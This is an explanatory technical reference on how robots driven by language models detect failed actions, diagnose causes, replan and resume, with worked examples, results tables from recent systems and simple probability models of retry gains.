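# Replanning after failed actions in robots run by language models: how much it helps and what it cannot fix

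## What does it mean for a robot to replan after a failure?

A robot replans when it compares an action's result with what it expected, finds a mismatch, and chooses new actions in response. Engineers have worked on this problem since robots first carried out their own plans. It has drawn new attention since 2022, when researchers began letting large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decide what robots do. A language model can write a sensible plan for an unfamiliar chore in seconds, but carrying it out is harder because the robot's fingers slip, doors stick, and objects turn out to be a few centimetres from where they appeared to be on camera.

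### A cup, a cupboard and a slipped grasp

Suppose someone asks a one-armed robot to put a cup in a kitchen cupboard. Its *perception*, meaning the cameras and touch sensors plus the software that interprets them, reports a cup on the counter and a closed cupboard door. The *planner*, here a language model, chooses the next steps: open the cupboard, pick up the cup, place it on the shelf. Each step is a *skill*, a ready-made action that the planner can call by name. *Low-level control* then turns a skill such as "pick up the cup" into motor commands that move the joints and close the fingers.

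The robot opens the door, reaches for the cup and closes its fingers. The cup slides out.

In an *execution failure*, the plan is sound but an action does not have its intended physical effect. A second try may be all the robot needs. A bad plan needs changing even if every motion succeeds. For example, if the plan puts "pick up the cup" before "open the cupboard", a one-handed robot could grasp the cup perfectly and then have no free hand to open the door. The two kinds of failure can be hard for the robot to tell apart. If a cup slips from the gripper, it may have slipped by chance, or it may be too heavy, in which case the plan rested on a false assumption and identical tries will keep failing.

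What the robot does next depends on how its designers built it.

An *open-loop* robot carries out its plan without changing it in response to what happens. If it fails to grasp an object, it still lifts its empty hand, moves to the cupboard, opens its fingers over the shelf and withdraws. If it then reports that the job is done, the report is a *false success*.

A robot that only *retries* detects that its hand is empty and repeats the same action. This works well when the slip was bad luck. If the cup now lies on its side, the same grasp from above may keep missing until the robot uses up its *step budget*, the number of action steps allowed in one attempt at the task (an *episode*).

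A robot that *replans* compares the state it expected, with the cup in its hand, to the state it finds, with its hand empty and the cup on its side. It might then grasp the cup around the body, or stand it upright first. It keeps the parts of the old plan that still make sense, so it does not open the cupboard again. It may also decide that a plain retry is the best move. A robot that only retries and one that replans both work in a *closed loop*, meaning they observe results during the episode, but only the replanning robot can change its approach. Neither can finish the task after an *irreversible failure*, such as the cup shattering on the floor.

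### Three ways a language model drives a robot

The division into planner, skills and control best describes the earliest of these systems. Language models now run robots in three ways, which differ in what the robot can change after a failure.

In April 2022 Google researchers released SayCan, which used a language model to break a chore into small steps that other software carried out (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). SayCan scored each available skill by multiplying the probability the language model gave it as the next step by a separately trained estimate of how promising it was from the robot's current position. The robot then performed the skill with the highest score. When a planner of this kind receives a report that the cup has slipped, it can call the pick skill again, pick up something else or move somewhere else first, but it cannot change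 how the pick skill closes the fingers.

**Writing control code.** Here the model writes a short program that moves the arm. Earlier systems of this type wrote the program once, before the arm moved. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model rewrite it during the episode. The model is a *vision-language model* (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. It writes a Python function that the simulated robot calls at every step for 50 steps. Then the model receives new camera images, its previous code and the movements that code produced, and writes the next version.

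Within a block of 50 steps, the function can adjust to fresh readings, but its logic stays fixed until the model rewrites it between blocks. If that logic closes the gripper too early, only a rewrite can fix it. In one episode, the gripper closed on a packet of chocolate pudding but failed to pick it up, and the model noted in its next program that "the previous block closed before the hand got low enough". The new code lowered the hand further before closing the gripper. A planner that can only choose skills cannot make that correction unless someone has built it into the skill.

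**Commanding or supervising movement.** In the third way, the model controls the arm more directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this approach to two Google models from 2023. PaLM-E issued English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model turned them into motion. RT-2 did not need the smaller model. It took an instruction and a camera image and output a row of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The robot moved a few inches, took another image and repeated the cycle, sometimes dozens of times for one task. A model trained on robot data to do this is called a *vision-language-action model* (VLA).

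A VLA is closed-loop in the sense that each movement depends on a new image. If the cup slips, the next image shows it on the counter, and the arm may well reach for it again. But a basic VLA doesn't output a prediction of what should happen, so there is no explicit comparison between prediction and result that could lead it to change its approach. Naouali and colleagues examined failed episodes of one such model, VLA-0, and found that it typically stalled or repeated its mistake, for instance by grasping just behind the object each time.

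General-purpose language models have recently begun to do this work without special robot training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself, though Williams notes that it pauses for seconds at a time between movements. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which the model either commanded the gripper directly or gave subgoals to a VLA, which then moved the arm unsupervised. In other tests, it reviewed the movements a VLA proposed and accepted, changed or rejected them before the arm moved. This kind of review could prevent some failures, such as by rejecting a grasp that was about to miss the cup in the earlier example. Conventional controllers still control the joints, and on a humanoid robot they also handle walking.

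The third way has advanced quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a robot-control index in which general language models hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) completed 61 of 100 episodes on a simulated humanoid. Skill-choosing is still used and remains the easiest of the three to follow, which is one reason to look at its origins.

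### Shakey and PLANEX

Roboticists call checking a plan while carrying it out *execution monitoring*. The idea goes back to Shakey, a robot developed from 1966 to 1972 at the laboratory now called SRI (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey The Robot*). Shakey had wheels, a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes from room to room. Its planning program, STRIPS, took a goal and a list of facts about the world, then searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true, using a description of what each action required and changed. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution.

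Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how PLANEX worked. For every point in a plan it computed the set of facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Call the set before step *i* K*ᵢ*. It contains whatever step *i* itself requires, plus everything in the following set K*ᵢ*₊₁ that step *i* does not supply. The last set is simply the goal. Applied to the cup, the method gives four sets:

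| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| Before "open the cupboard" | hand empty, cup on counter |
| Before "pick up the cup" | hand empty, cup on counter, door open |
| Before "place the cup" | cup in hand, door open |
| Goal | cup in cupboard |

After every action, PLANEX searched these sets from the bottom up and performed the step for the first one it could prove true. After the slip, the goal is false and the cup is not in the hand, but the hand is empty, the cup is on the counter and the door is open. PLANEX would therefore run "pick up the cup" again. Neither retrying nor skipping a step needs a special rule. If a person had put the cup away in the meantime, the search would stop at the goal. If the cup had rolled onto the floor, no set would hold, and PLANEX would call STRIPS for a short new plan leading back to any point on the old one.

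Fikes worked through a scenario in which Shakey uses all of these responses. The task is to push three boxes together. The robot bumps into a box missing from its map, adds the box to the map and sets off again. It finds that another box is already where the plan would have moved it, and skips the push. Then it reaches a door marked open on its map and finds it closed. None of the sets of facts needed to continue the plan holds any longer, so STRIPS plans a route through a third room.

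A year later, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) made the scheme more flexible in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* by storing plans with blanks in place of particular doors and boxes. PLANEX could then repeat a failed part of a plan with a different door and often avoid calling STRIPS. The three wrote that making a whole new plan after every step would remove many of the difficulties of execution but would be "too costly". STRIPS took more than twelve minutes on their computer to find one seven-step plan from scratch. The model that Naouali and colleagues used writes a replacement program in a median of about 19 seconds, and their system calls the model for a new one every 50 steps, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

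PLANEX could respond only to differences covered by its list of facts, a limit that faster computers do not remove. A cup lying on its side is still "on the counter", so PLANEX would repeat the grasp that had just failed unless someone had foreseen toppled cups and written a fact for them. Language models seemed to offer a way around this, since almost anything that can go wrong with a cup can be described in a sentence.

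### Inner Monologue

SayCan treated each step as successful and went on to the next. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) kept the language model as planner but updated its prompt with reports of what had happened. After a failed grasp, the prompt would include "pick up the coffee cup [success: no]", and the model continued from there. A second kind of report listed the objects in view. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to use both. In one, the robot fails to pick up an object and tries the same pick again, which is a retry. In another, the robot has planned to fetch water, but the report lists tea, grapefruit soda and crisps and no water, so the robot takes the soda instead, which is replanning.

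The largest real-world test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with SayCan as the comparison. In some runs people interfered so that skills failed on purpose. Over 120 evaluations the success rates were:

| Tasks | No feedback (SayCan) | Success reports | Success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling and moving between places | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
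| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Handling and moving, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All** | **30.8%** | **48.7%** | **60.4%** |

The overall success rate nearly doubled, but that gain depends heavily on how often the experimenters interfered. Without interference, the full system gained between 17 and 25 percentage points. With interference, it gained 75 points on one group of tasks, because a robot that never repeats a failed step has almost no chance once someone has made a step fail. People watching the scene also supplied the object lists, so the results in the last column are better than the robot could have achieved alone.

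In a smaller test on a real tabletop arm, software rather than people identified the objects and judged whether each move had worked. The researchers added random error to the arm's movements and ran each of two tasks ten times. The robot succeeded in 20% of runs when it looked only once, at the start, and in 90% when it received both kinds of report after every step. With either kind alone, it succeeded in 40 to 45%. Part of the improvement had little to do with recovering from failure, because one block in the stacking task was hidden at first and a robot that looked only once could easily leave it out of the plan. In a simulated version with deliberate noise, feedback on progress raised success at sorting blocks into matching bowls from 56% to 82%, but raised success at stacking all the blocks at a chosen side or corner only from 0% to 6%.

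Huang and colleagues reported several remaining problems. When the success detector raised a *false alarm*, reporting failure after an action had worked, the robot made needless extra attempts. When the detector missed a real failure, the planner continued as if the action had worked. Sometimes the model ignored the feedback and planned actions with objects that were not in the scene. The robot's skills also limited what it could do, however well the model reasoned.

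The planners in those experiments are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but two questions from the experiments still apply to any newer system. The first is how much replanning adds to *single-attempt success* (the share of episodes a robot completes with no retry or replanning) beyond the gains from better information and plain repetition. The second is which failures remain when the robot is free to observe, think and act again.

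## How does a recovery loop work?

A recovery loop has five stages: a trigger starts it, the system diagnoses the cause, the planner revises the plan, the robot resumes the task, and a stopping rule ends the loop. Inner Monologue left most of this to one language model with one growing prompt. Newer systems tend to split the stages between separate pieces of software, so it is easier to see where a recovery breaks down. In outline:

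```
plan  = make_plan(goal, observe())
tries = 0

while steps remain in the budget:
    scene = observe()
    if scene meets the goal: return "done"

    problem = none
    step = next unfinished step of plan
    if there is no such step:
        problem = "plan finished, goal not met"
    else if scene does not fit step:        # check before acting
        problem = the mismatch
    else:
        error = run(step)                   # error from the skill
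        scene = observe()
        if error, or scene lacks the expected result:   # check after acting
            problem = error or missing result
        else:
            mark step as finished

    if problem:
        cause = diagnose(problem, scene, history)
        if cause is beyond the robot, or tries = limit:
            return "ask for help"
        plan  = revise(plan, cause, scene)
        tries = tries + 1

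return "out of budget"
```

Few systems implement every line of the loop. In a robot that only retries, `revise` returns the old plan. PLANEX had no `diagnose` because it chose the next step directly from its list of facts.

### What triggers the loop

The simplest trigger is an error that the skill itself returns. *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (Schlesinger, Guha and Biswas, 2024) presents RoboRepair, in which a language model writes task programs for office and household robots. Recovery starts when a command such as "go to conference room 3" returns an error, or when a person interrupts. Relying on returned errors requires no camera images, but it misses any failure that the skill's software doesn't detect. For example, a gripper that closes without grasping anything may report only that it has closed.

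A check after each action can catch such cases. *LangPert* (Yin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gave a VLM four frames from each of two cameras after every skill and asked it whether the robot had carried out the action and whether anything else had changed. The second question covers problems the robot did not cause. In one example, the robot correctly puts a shoe into a brown box while another box appears on the table. A monitor that checked only the action would report success, and the robot might pack everything else into the wrong box.

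Some unexpected outcomes don't require a new plan. *MoMaStage* (2026) describes a mobile robot that checks its own body continuously but calls the language model only when an outcome invalidates the rest of the plan.

A robot can also check before it acts. Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, had the robot build a *scene graph* before each subtask. This is a list of the objects in view, their states ("open", "empty") and their spatial relations ("on top of", "near"). The system compares the graph with stored graphs from earlier occasions when the same subtask could go ahead, and computes a similarity score:

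S = (S_objects + S_relations + S_structure) / 3

S_objects measures how well the objects match, with a penalty for extra or missing ones. S_relations is the number of matching relations divided by the number of distinct relations in the two graphs together. S_structure compares how many relations each object has. Suppose the robot is about to put a mug in a coffee machine, and the stored graph contains only those two objects and one relation between them. If the camera now also shows a cup in the machine, which adds two relations, the score cannot exceed (2/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. This is below the 0.85 threshold used in the experiments, so the language model examines the scene. If it judges the difference harmless, the robot goes ahead and stores the scene as a new reference. In this example, it finds that the cup is in the way and writes a new sequence: put the mug down, take the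 cup out, put it on the counter, pick up the mug, and place it in the machine.

The comparison below comes from a household simulator. RoboFail is a set of 100 failure scenarios from earlier research, and the researchers created the other 150.

| When the system checks | Success, RoboFail | Success, own scenarios | Mean time, own scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 109 s |
| After the whole task | 64.0% | 58.7% | 195 s |
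| After each subtask | 67.8% | 66.7% | 169 s |
| Before each subtask | 72.0% | 78.7% | 143 s |

On RoboFail, checking before each subtask led to success in only about four more scenarios per hundred than checking afterwards. The 12-point gap on the other set is less surprising, since the researchers designed that set to test early detection. Timing alone does not explain the gain, because when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged raw images before each subtask without the scene graphs, success on RoboFail was 46.8%, lower than with checks afterwards. A check before a subtask cannot stop the robot from dropping something halfway through a movement, though the check before the next subtask can detect the empty hand.

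A robot can also check and correct its own position. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, added a check that estimates the distance to an object before the arm moves. If the object is slightly too far away, the robot shifts its base. If it is well out of reach, the robot plans a path to a better spot. The check covers only distance, so an obstacle can still block the arm.

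### Finding the cause

Detecting a mismatch is of limited use without an explanation of the problem. When Yu and colleagues removed the step in which the model generates that explanation, the success rate in their simulator tests fell from 75.7% to 37.7%.

The simplest diagnosis checks a skill's *preconditions*, the conditions that must hold before it can run, and reports the one that fails. In *CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, ordinary code outside the language model tests each skill's preconditions against the robot's current state. If one fails, the code describes the failure in a sentence and adds it to the prompt along with the task and the steps so far. In one example, the plan for a four-legged robot preparing for a run had it walk to the shoes while it was still on the floor. The code added the error "I am sitting down" to the prompt, and the model put "stand up" before the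 walk. If the robot's only hand is full, the same procedure prompts the model for a step that empties the hand.

In VirtualHome, a simulated home, human raters scored the correctness of CAPE's plans at 49.6%, against 28.9% for SayCan's. Like PLANEX, CAPE needs someone to write down each precondition in advance. The remedies don't have to be written in advance, because the language model can propose one that fits the task.

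CAPE's errors describe what is wrong now, but the mistake that caused the problem may have happened several steps earlier. *Automatic Failure Recovery for End-User Programs on Service Mobile Robots* (Hammond, Biswas and Guha, 2019) describes work with an armless robot that asks people to load and unload packages. Suppose the robot collects packages A and B in the mail room, hands over A at the first stop, and finds at the second that B is missing. Someone in the mail room may have pressed "confirm" without loading B, or the person at the first stop may have taken both packages.

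Their system, RTPL, keeps a probability for every fact it cannot observe and links those facts across time in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events influence which. When something goes wrong, it reasons backwards to the likeliest cause. To take made-up numbers, let the chance that B was never loaded be 10%, and the chance that someone took it at the first stop, if it was loaded, be 2%. Given that B is missing, the probability that it was never loaded is

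0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

RTPL therefore attributes the failure to the mail room and re-runs the part of the program that starts there. An expert must first supply the probabilities and a model of each action.

RoboRepair, which Guha and Biswas helped to build five years later, does not use the network. It records a *trace* of everything the program did: the rooms the robot visited, the objects it saw in each, the questions it asked, the answers, and what it is carrying. The language model receives this trace with the old program and the error, and writes a recovery program. RoboRepair has no separate step that names a root cause, so any linking of a symptom to an earlier mistake happens inside the model. This makes RoboRepair far more flexible than RTPL, but leaves no explicit diagnosis to check.

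With GPT-4o, RoboRepair succeeded in 57% of runs across eleven simulated tasks, compared with 16% for a system that wrote one program with error handling built in. Much of that gap has little to do with diagnosis, because in eight of the eleven tasks the problem was a person interrupting with new information, which a fixed program could not use. A model can also repeat its own mistake when it tries to recover. In the coffee task, the model sent the robot to a nonexistent room called "coffee machine", and its recovery programs contained the same error.

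LangPert makes the reasoning explicit by having the model answer questions in a fixed order: whether the robot can still complete the task, whether it has lost any progress, and what could go wrong in the next operation. In one example, the robot fails to put a blue block into a bowl, and a second blue block appears. The model concludes that the task is still possible and the finished work is intact, but that the robot might now grasp the wrong block. It therefore has the robot discard the second block before trying the first one again.

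A repair can work even when the diagnosis behind it is incomplete. *RoboDx* (2026), a test of coding agents that repair robot software, opens with a robot that drives off its route. One fault makes it steer too weakly, and another has removed the speed limit for turns. The agent corrects the steering and every test drive succeeds, but the speed limit is still missing. The tests of behaviour did not expose this second fault because it made no difference in those drives.

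Wang and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they sorted 81 failed episodes of a simulated mobile robot by cause. They attributed each failure to the earliest error that blocked the task and that the robot did not correct within its next three replanning attempts. If the robot never picks up an object, for example, the failure counts as a grasping error, even though the placement also fails later. By this rule, 21% of the failures came from planning, 26% from navigation or a badly placed base, and 53% from manipulation. A planner that only reorders skills would have trouble with many of the manipulation failures.

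### How deep the revision goes

Once the system has identified a cause for the failure, it can change what the robot does. The options below are ordered from the smallest change to the largest.

| What changes | Faults it can reach | Example it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same action again | Chance slips, brief sensor errors | The cup now lies on its side |
| Parameters, such as the target position | An object or destination that has moved | The object needs a different kind of grasp |
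| Choice or order of skills | Missing steps, obstacles, a need for another method | An error inside a skill |
| Control code | Faulty movement logic or image processing | A weak motor, a shattered cup |

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiMuRe*, tested several of these depths on the same tasks. They took 30 programs for a simulated arm and disturbed the scene while each was running, in 801 cases. The original programs already contained their own checks and retries. The shallowest addition replays part of the old program at a new position. If the object's centre has moved by δ, the system adds δ to every recorded position **q** of the gripper:

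**q**′ = **q** + δ

The recorded angle of the gripper stays as it was. Another addition is a set of ready-made recovery skills, which can choose a new angle from the object's measured shape or hand the grasp to a VLA. The deepest lets a language model write a new program from the existing functions and skills. The numbers of completed tasks were:

| Disturbance (cases) | Original program | Shifted replay | Recovery skills | Both | Both, then new program |
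|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object slips in the grip (90) | 38 | 72 | 49 | 70 | 76 |
| Object moves sideways (90) | 32 | 55 | 38 | 56 | 66 |
| Destination moves 12 cm (90) | 49 | 77 | 49 | 77 | 77 |
| Object turns to a new pose (81) | 26 | 26 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Object tips over (90) | 43 | 44 | 56 | 55 | 59 |
| **All nine types (801)** | **470** | **590** | **525** | **622** | **656** |

Shifted replay did not help when objects were in a new pose, as expected, because it keeps the old gripper angle. Recovery skills rescued 21 of those cases, and adding the language model rescued no more. The language model did help when objects had slipped or moved, but part of that gain may come from extra time, since only the version with the language model had 400 steps beyond the usual 1,000.

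None of these versions could change the code inside a skill. Naouali and colleagues' system can rewrite its control code during an episode. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) lets a coding agent change even more, including the image processing, but only between episodes. It therefore improves the next attempt and cannot save the current one.

In one of Kumar's simulated tasks, the arm had to stack one cube on another with a tolerance of about 2 cm. The agent adjusted the controller, including its thresholds, through several versions, but success stayed at 0%. It then worked out that errors of 5 to 8 cm were too large and too regular to come from the settings, and found a wrong sign in the formula that converts camera pixels into positions. Correcting the sign raised success to 33%, and correcting a second vision error and the calibration raised it to 70%. Choosing different skills could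 not have fixed the wrong sign.

After 20 versions, the controller succeeded 91% of the time. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. The agent correctly identified this problem from the images and could change any line of the code, but it never found a way to avoid the collision.

Deeper revisions are also slower. In DiMuRe, episodes that called the language model averaged 63 seconds on that stage, while the shallower recoveries took about two seconds. The system therefore tries shifted replay first, then a new grasp, then the VLA.

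### Resuming the task

Before going on, the robot needs to know whether the recovery worked. DiMuRe tests a new grasp by moving the gripper at least 2.5 cm and comparing its displacement with the object's:

e = ‖(change in object position) − (change in gripper position)‖

If the object is in the hand, the two move together and e is close to zero. The system confirms a grasp only if e is below 3.5 cm, the gripper opening is between 3 and 70 mm, and there is evidence that nothing else supports the object. If the camera cannot see the object well enough, the system treats the grasp as unconfirmed.

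The robot must then avoid repeating finished work. RoboRepair's recovery programs do this by reading the trace. In one task, the robot is collecting expense reports from every office when an employee interrupts to say that he will send his later. The recovery program has the robot put his report back and then visit only the remaining offices.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to resume tasks on real robots. One model does the task and another repairs the scene, for instance by pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. A vision-language model then compares the repaired scene with images from the start of the episode to check whether the task can go ahead, though the objects don't have to be exactly where they started. If it can, the arm returns to its home position and the task model begins a new attempt. The system doesn't have to work out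 exactly where in the task to rejoin, but the task model must be able to work from a half-finished scene.

A repaired plan can contain a new mistake, so MoMaStage simulates the robot's state through the whole revised sequence before running it, and sends any errors back to the model. The plan also needs an update if a person has helped. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) points out that a planner that isn't told what the helper did will continue as if the scene hadn't changed.

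### When the loop stops

A loop should end when the task is complete, when the robot cannot complete it, or when the loop reaches its limit. LangPert's planner outputs "done" when the task is complete and alerts the user if a necessary object has disappeared. Liu and colleagues' system hands control to a person when it has no suitable recovery or the recovery fails.

A recovery loop can have several limits. DiMuRe starts a grasp recovery only if at least 250 steps remain, and it reserves 150 of them for finishing the task afterwards. It also allows three recovery attempts per task. The system considers recovery options in a fixed order and counts each one as an attempt even if it rejects the option as unsuitable, so the attempts can run out before it reaches the right one. If the language model proposes to stop without measurements that show the task is complete, the system asks it to look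 again, at most twice under the general rule. This guards against false reports of success, while the limit prevents the checks from repeating indefinitely.

### Where recoveries are lost

A robot completes its task after a failure only if every stage of the loop succeeds. Cornelio and Diab (2024), in *Recover*, reported results for several of these stages in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. They combined 12 kitchen tasks with 12 types of failure, which gave 90 workable pairs. After each action, the system updated a scene graph and applied hand-written rules to it. For example, it inferred a drop if the robot had been holding an object and should still have been holding it after the action, but its hand was empty. GPT-4 then used the failure, a stored recovery strategy and the state of the scene to write a new plan.

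The rules detected every failure. The system recovered from about 70% of them, in easy and complex tasks alike. It completed the task in 59% of cases for easy tasks, with up to 20 steps, and in 33% for complex ones. Cornelio and Diab do not specify whether those last two figures are shares of all failures or only of the failures from which the system recovered, and the difference is large:

| Out of 100 detected failures | Easy tasks | Complex tasks |
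|---|---|---|
| System recovers | about 70 | about 70 |
| Task completed, if the rate covers all failures | 59 | 33 |
| Task completed, if the rate covers recovered failures only | about 41 | about 23 |

Many tasks, especially long ones, failed after the robot had dealt with the original problem. Cornelio and Diab attribute this to the longer plans, which gave GPT-4 more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4 often planned for two arms, even when the prompt mentioned that the robot had only one.

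The perfect detection rate depended on unusually favorable conditions. The simulator supplied the correct objects, states and sounds, the original plans were correct apart from the planted failure, and each task contained at most one failure. A real robot would also lose some cases at the first stage, because it would fail to detect some failures.

Newer systems add more checks between the repair and the end of the task. DiMuRe verifies each recovery attempt, and Yu and colleagues' robot inspects the scene again before every subtask. Some failures still go unrecovered. Yi and colleagues could independently identify the first fault in 161 of their 801 cases. The full system responded to 126 of those faults and then completed the task in 101 cases, or 63% of the 161. It named the fault correctly only 57 times. It never correctly diagnosed a change in an object's position or pose, but it often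 succeeded in those cases by measuring the object's current position and adjusting the grasp.

Liu and colleagues report that recovery skills raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 77.5% to 87.5%. This gain is smaller than in many simulator tests, but their task model had already learned from earlier failures and human demonstrations.

Recovery can also spoil an attempt that would have worked. When Yi and colleagues moved the destination by 6 cm, the original program completed 79 of 90 tasks, and adding the shallower recoveries cut that to 67. When they moved it by 12 cm, the same recoveries raised completed tasks from 49 to 77. The total of 801 cases leaves out the 6 cm tests. With them included, the shallower recoveries still raise success from 62% to 77%.

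## How large a gain should one expect, and what is a fair comparison?

A recovery loop can raise success only if first attempts fail often enough to leave room for improvement, and only if the robot can tell which ones failed. A small probability model shows how much these conditions matter. The model is this reference's own illustration, with invented inputs. It has four quantities:

- p is the chance that an attempt works.
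- d is the chance that the robot notices a failure.
- f is the chance of a false alarm after an attempt that worked.
- r is the chance that a failure leaves a state from which the robot can still finish.

### One retry

Suppose the robot may retry once, failures never do lasting damage (r = 1), and the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first (probability p). If the robot classifies the first attempt as a failure, it starts the action over, and the second result replaces the first.

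| First attempt | Robot's judgement | Chance | Chance of final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Correct | p(1 − f) | 1 |
| Works | False alarm | pf | p |
| Fails | Notices | (1 − p)d | p |
| Fails | Misses it | (1 − p)(1 − d) | 0 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives

p(1 − f) + p²f + p(1 − p)d = p + p(1 − p)(d − f)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the detector flags a fraction d of failures and a fraction f of successes, then retrying once after each flag gives an expected gain of **p(1 − p)(d − f)**. A retry helps only if d exceeds f. If the detector flags 30% of failures and 30% of successes, the robot redoes a random sample of its attempts, and its expected success rate stays at p.

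The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a retry adds 17.5 percentage points for a robot that succeeds half the time, but only about 3 for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

Long tasks magnify small gains per step. If a task has ten steps and each works 90% of the time, the robot completes the whole task in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of episodes. If the robot can retry each step once, with d = 0.7 and f = 0, each step works with probability 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.963, and all ten work in 69% of episodes. The retry adds 6 points per step and 34 points for the whole task, so the same recovery loop can show a much smaller gain on a single grasp than on a long chore.

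### Why more retries stop helping

Now drop the limit on attempts, let some failures be irreversible, and set f to zero. Call the chance of eventual success S. Either the first attempt works, or it fails, the robot notices, the state is recoverable, and the robot is back where it began:

S = p + (1 − p)drS, so **S = p / (1 − (1 − p)dr)**

With p = 0.4, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, S is about 70%. The first retry raises success from 40% to 57%, the second to 65% and the third to 68%. Unlimited further retries add only about two points. With unlimited retries, 21.1% of episodes end in a failure the robot never detected, and 8.5% in one it detected but could not undo.

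Retrying has the same kind of limit in software. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. The search ends when a program passes, even if it is wrong, and allowing more attempts does not make such false passes rarer. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed stricter ones, so some of these models could never match a single attempt by a stronger model, however many tries they had. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) extends this limit to correlated errors. A robot's errors are probably correlated, since a robot that mistakes an empty gripper for a full one in a camera image may well do so again from the same angle.

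The weakest assumption in the model is that p is the same for every task. Suppose instead that half the tasks work 80% of the time and the other half never work. The average is still 40%, but retries now run out of tasks they can rescue. With perfect detection and no lasting damage:

| Attempts allowed | Every task works 40% of the time | Half work 80% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
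| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

If p has mean m and variance V across tasks, the average gain from one retry is (d − f)(m(1 − m) − V). In the mixed case V is 0.16, which cuts the gain from 24 points to 8. A run of failures is also evidence that the task is hopeless, which matters for deciding when to stop retrying.

Robots do face such mixtures. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *slips*, such as a missed grasp, from *traps*, in which the approach itself is wrong. One of its simulated locks opens only if the key turns counterclockwise, so a robot that keeps turning the key clockwise will fail however carefully it does so.

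Their benchmark consists of tasks built around traps, and one part of it nearly matches the conditions in the table. After each failed attempt, the simulator restored the scene and an outside judge reported the failure. Xie and colleagues gave each retry to a fresh copy of the model with no memory of the earlier attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of first attempts. If every task had had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, the model would have completed 83% of tasks within three attempts, but it completed only 62%.

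The chance that a retry works also depends on what went wrong. In simulated tests by Sharma, Hu and colleagues (*RoboARCade*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's next try succeeded 33% of the time when it had failed by carrying out a sound approach imprecisely. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, failed because its approach was wrong, it usually tried the same approach again, and its next try succeeded only 2% of the time.

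### What counts as another attempt

Researchers use "multiple attempts" for at least four different designs.

| Design | Scene at the start of the next attempt | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Retry within the episode | As the failure left it | Everything the robot has seen and done |
| Fresh trial after a reset | Restored | Nothing, or notes, code or a full history |
| Best of k trials | Restored each time | Nothing |
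| Practice before a test | A new test scene | Notes or code from practice |

**Retries within an episode** most closely resemble a robot working alone in a kitchen, because all four quantities in the model apply. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested this design by allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps without resetting the scene, so any liquid spilled early stayed on the table.

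**A reset** sets r to 1. Often a person or the simulator also tells the system that it has failed, which sets d to 1 and f to 0. *RegHarness* (2026) describes trials of this kind on a real robot arm. An operator judged the first attempt, put the objects back by hand if it had failed, and started a second attempt with the system's diagnosis of the first as input. A higher success rate on the second attempt is not evidence that the robot could have noticed the failure or tidied up after it without help.

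Kumar's Act-Observe-Rewrite, in which a coding agent rewrites the controller between episodes, also depends on resets. In its simplest task, lifting a cube, the arm spent all 500 steps of the first episode trying to reach the cube. The agent traced this to a depth estimate that was off by 2.5 cm. In the second episode the gripper pressed downward while closing and failed to hold the cube, so the agent made the gripper stay still as it closed. The third episode succeeded, as did four randomised repeats.

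In another task the arm had to put a cola can in a bin. The first controller looked for a silver can, but the can appeared red on camera. The second averaged the positions of all red pixels, including those of a red marker on the bin, and sent the arm to the wrong place. The third controller succeeded and then completed 20 out of 20 randomised repeats. These repeats measure how well a debugged controller works on its first try, not how well a robot recovers during an episode.

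**Best of k** comes from tests of software agents. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines *pass@k* as the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If a system has succeeded C times in N attempts, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

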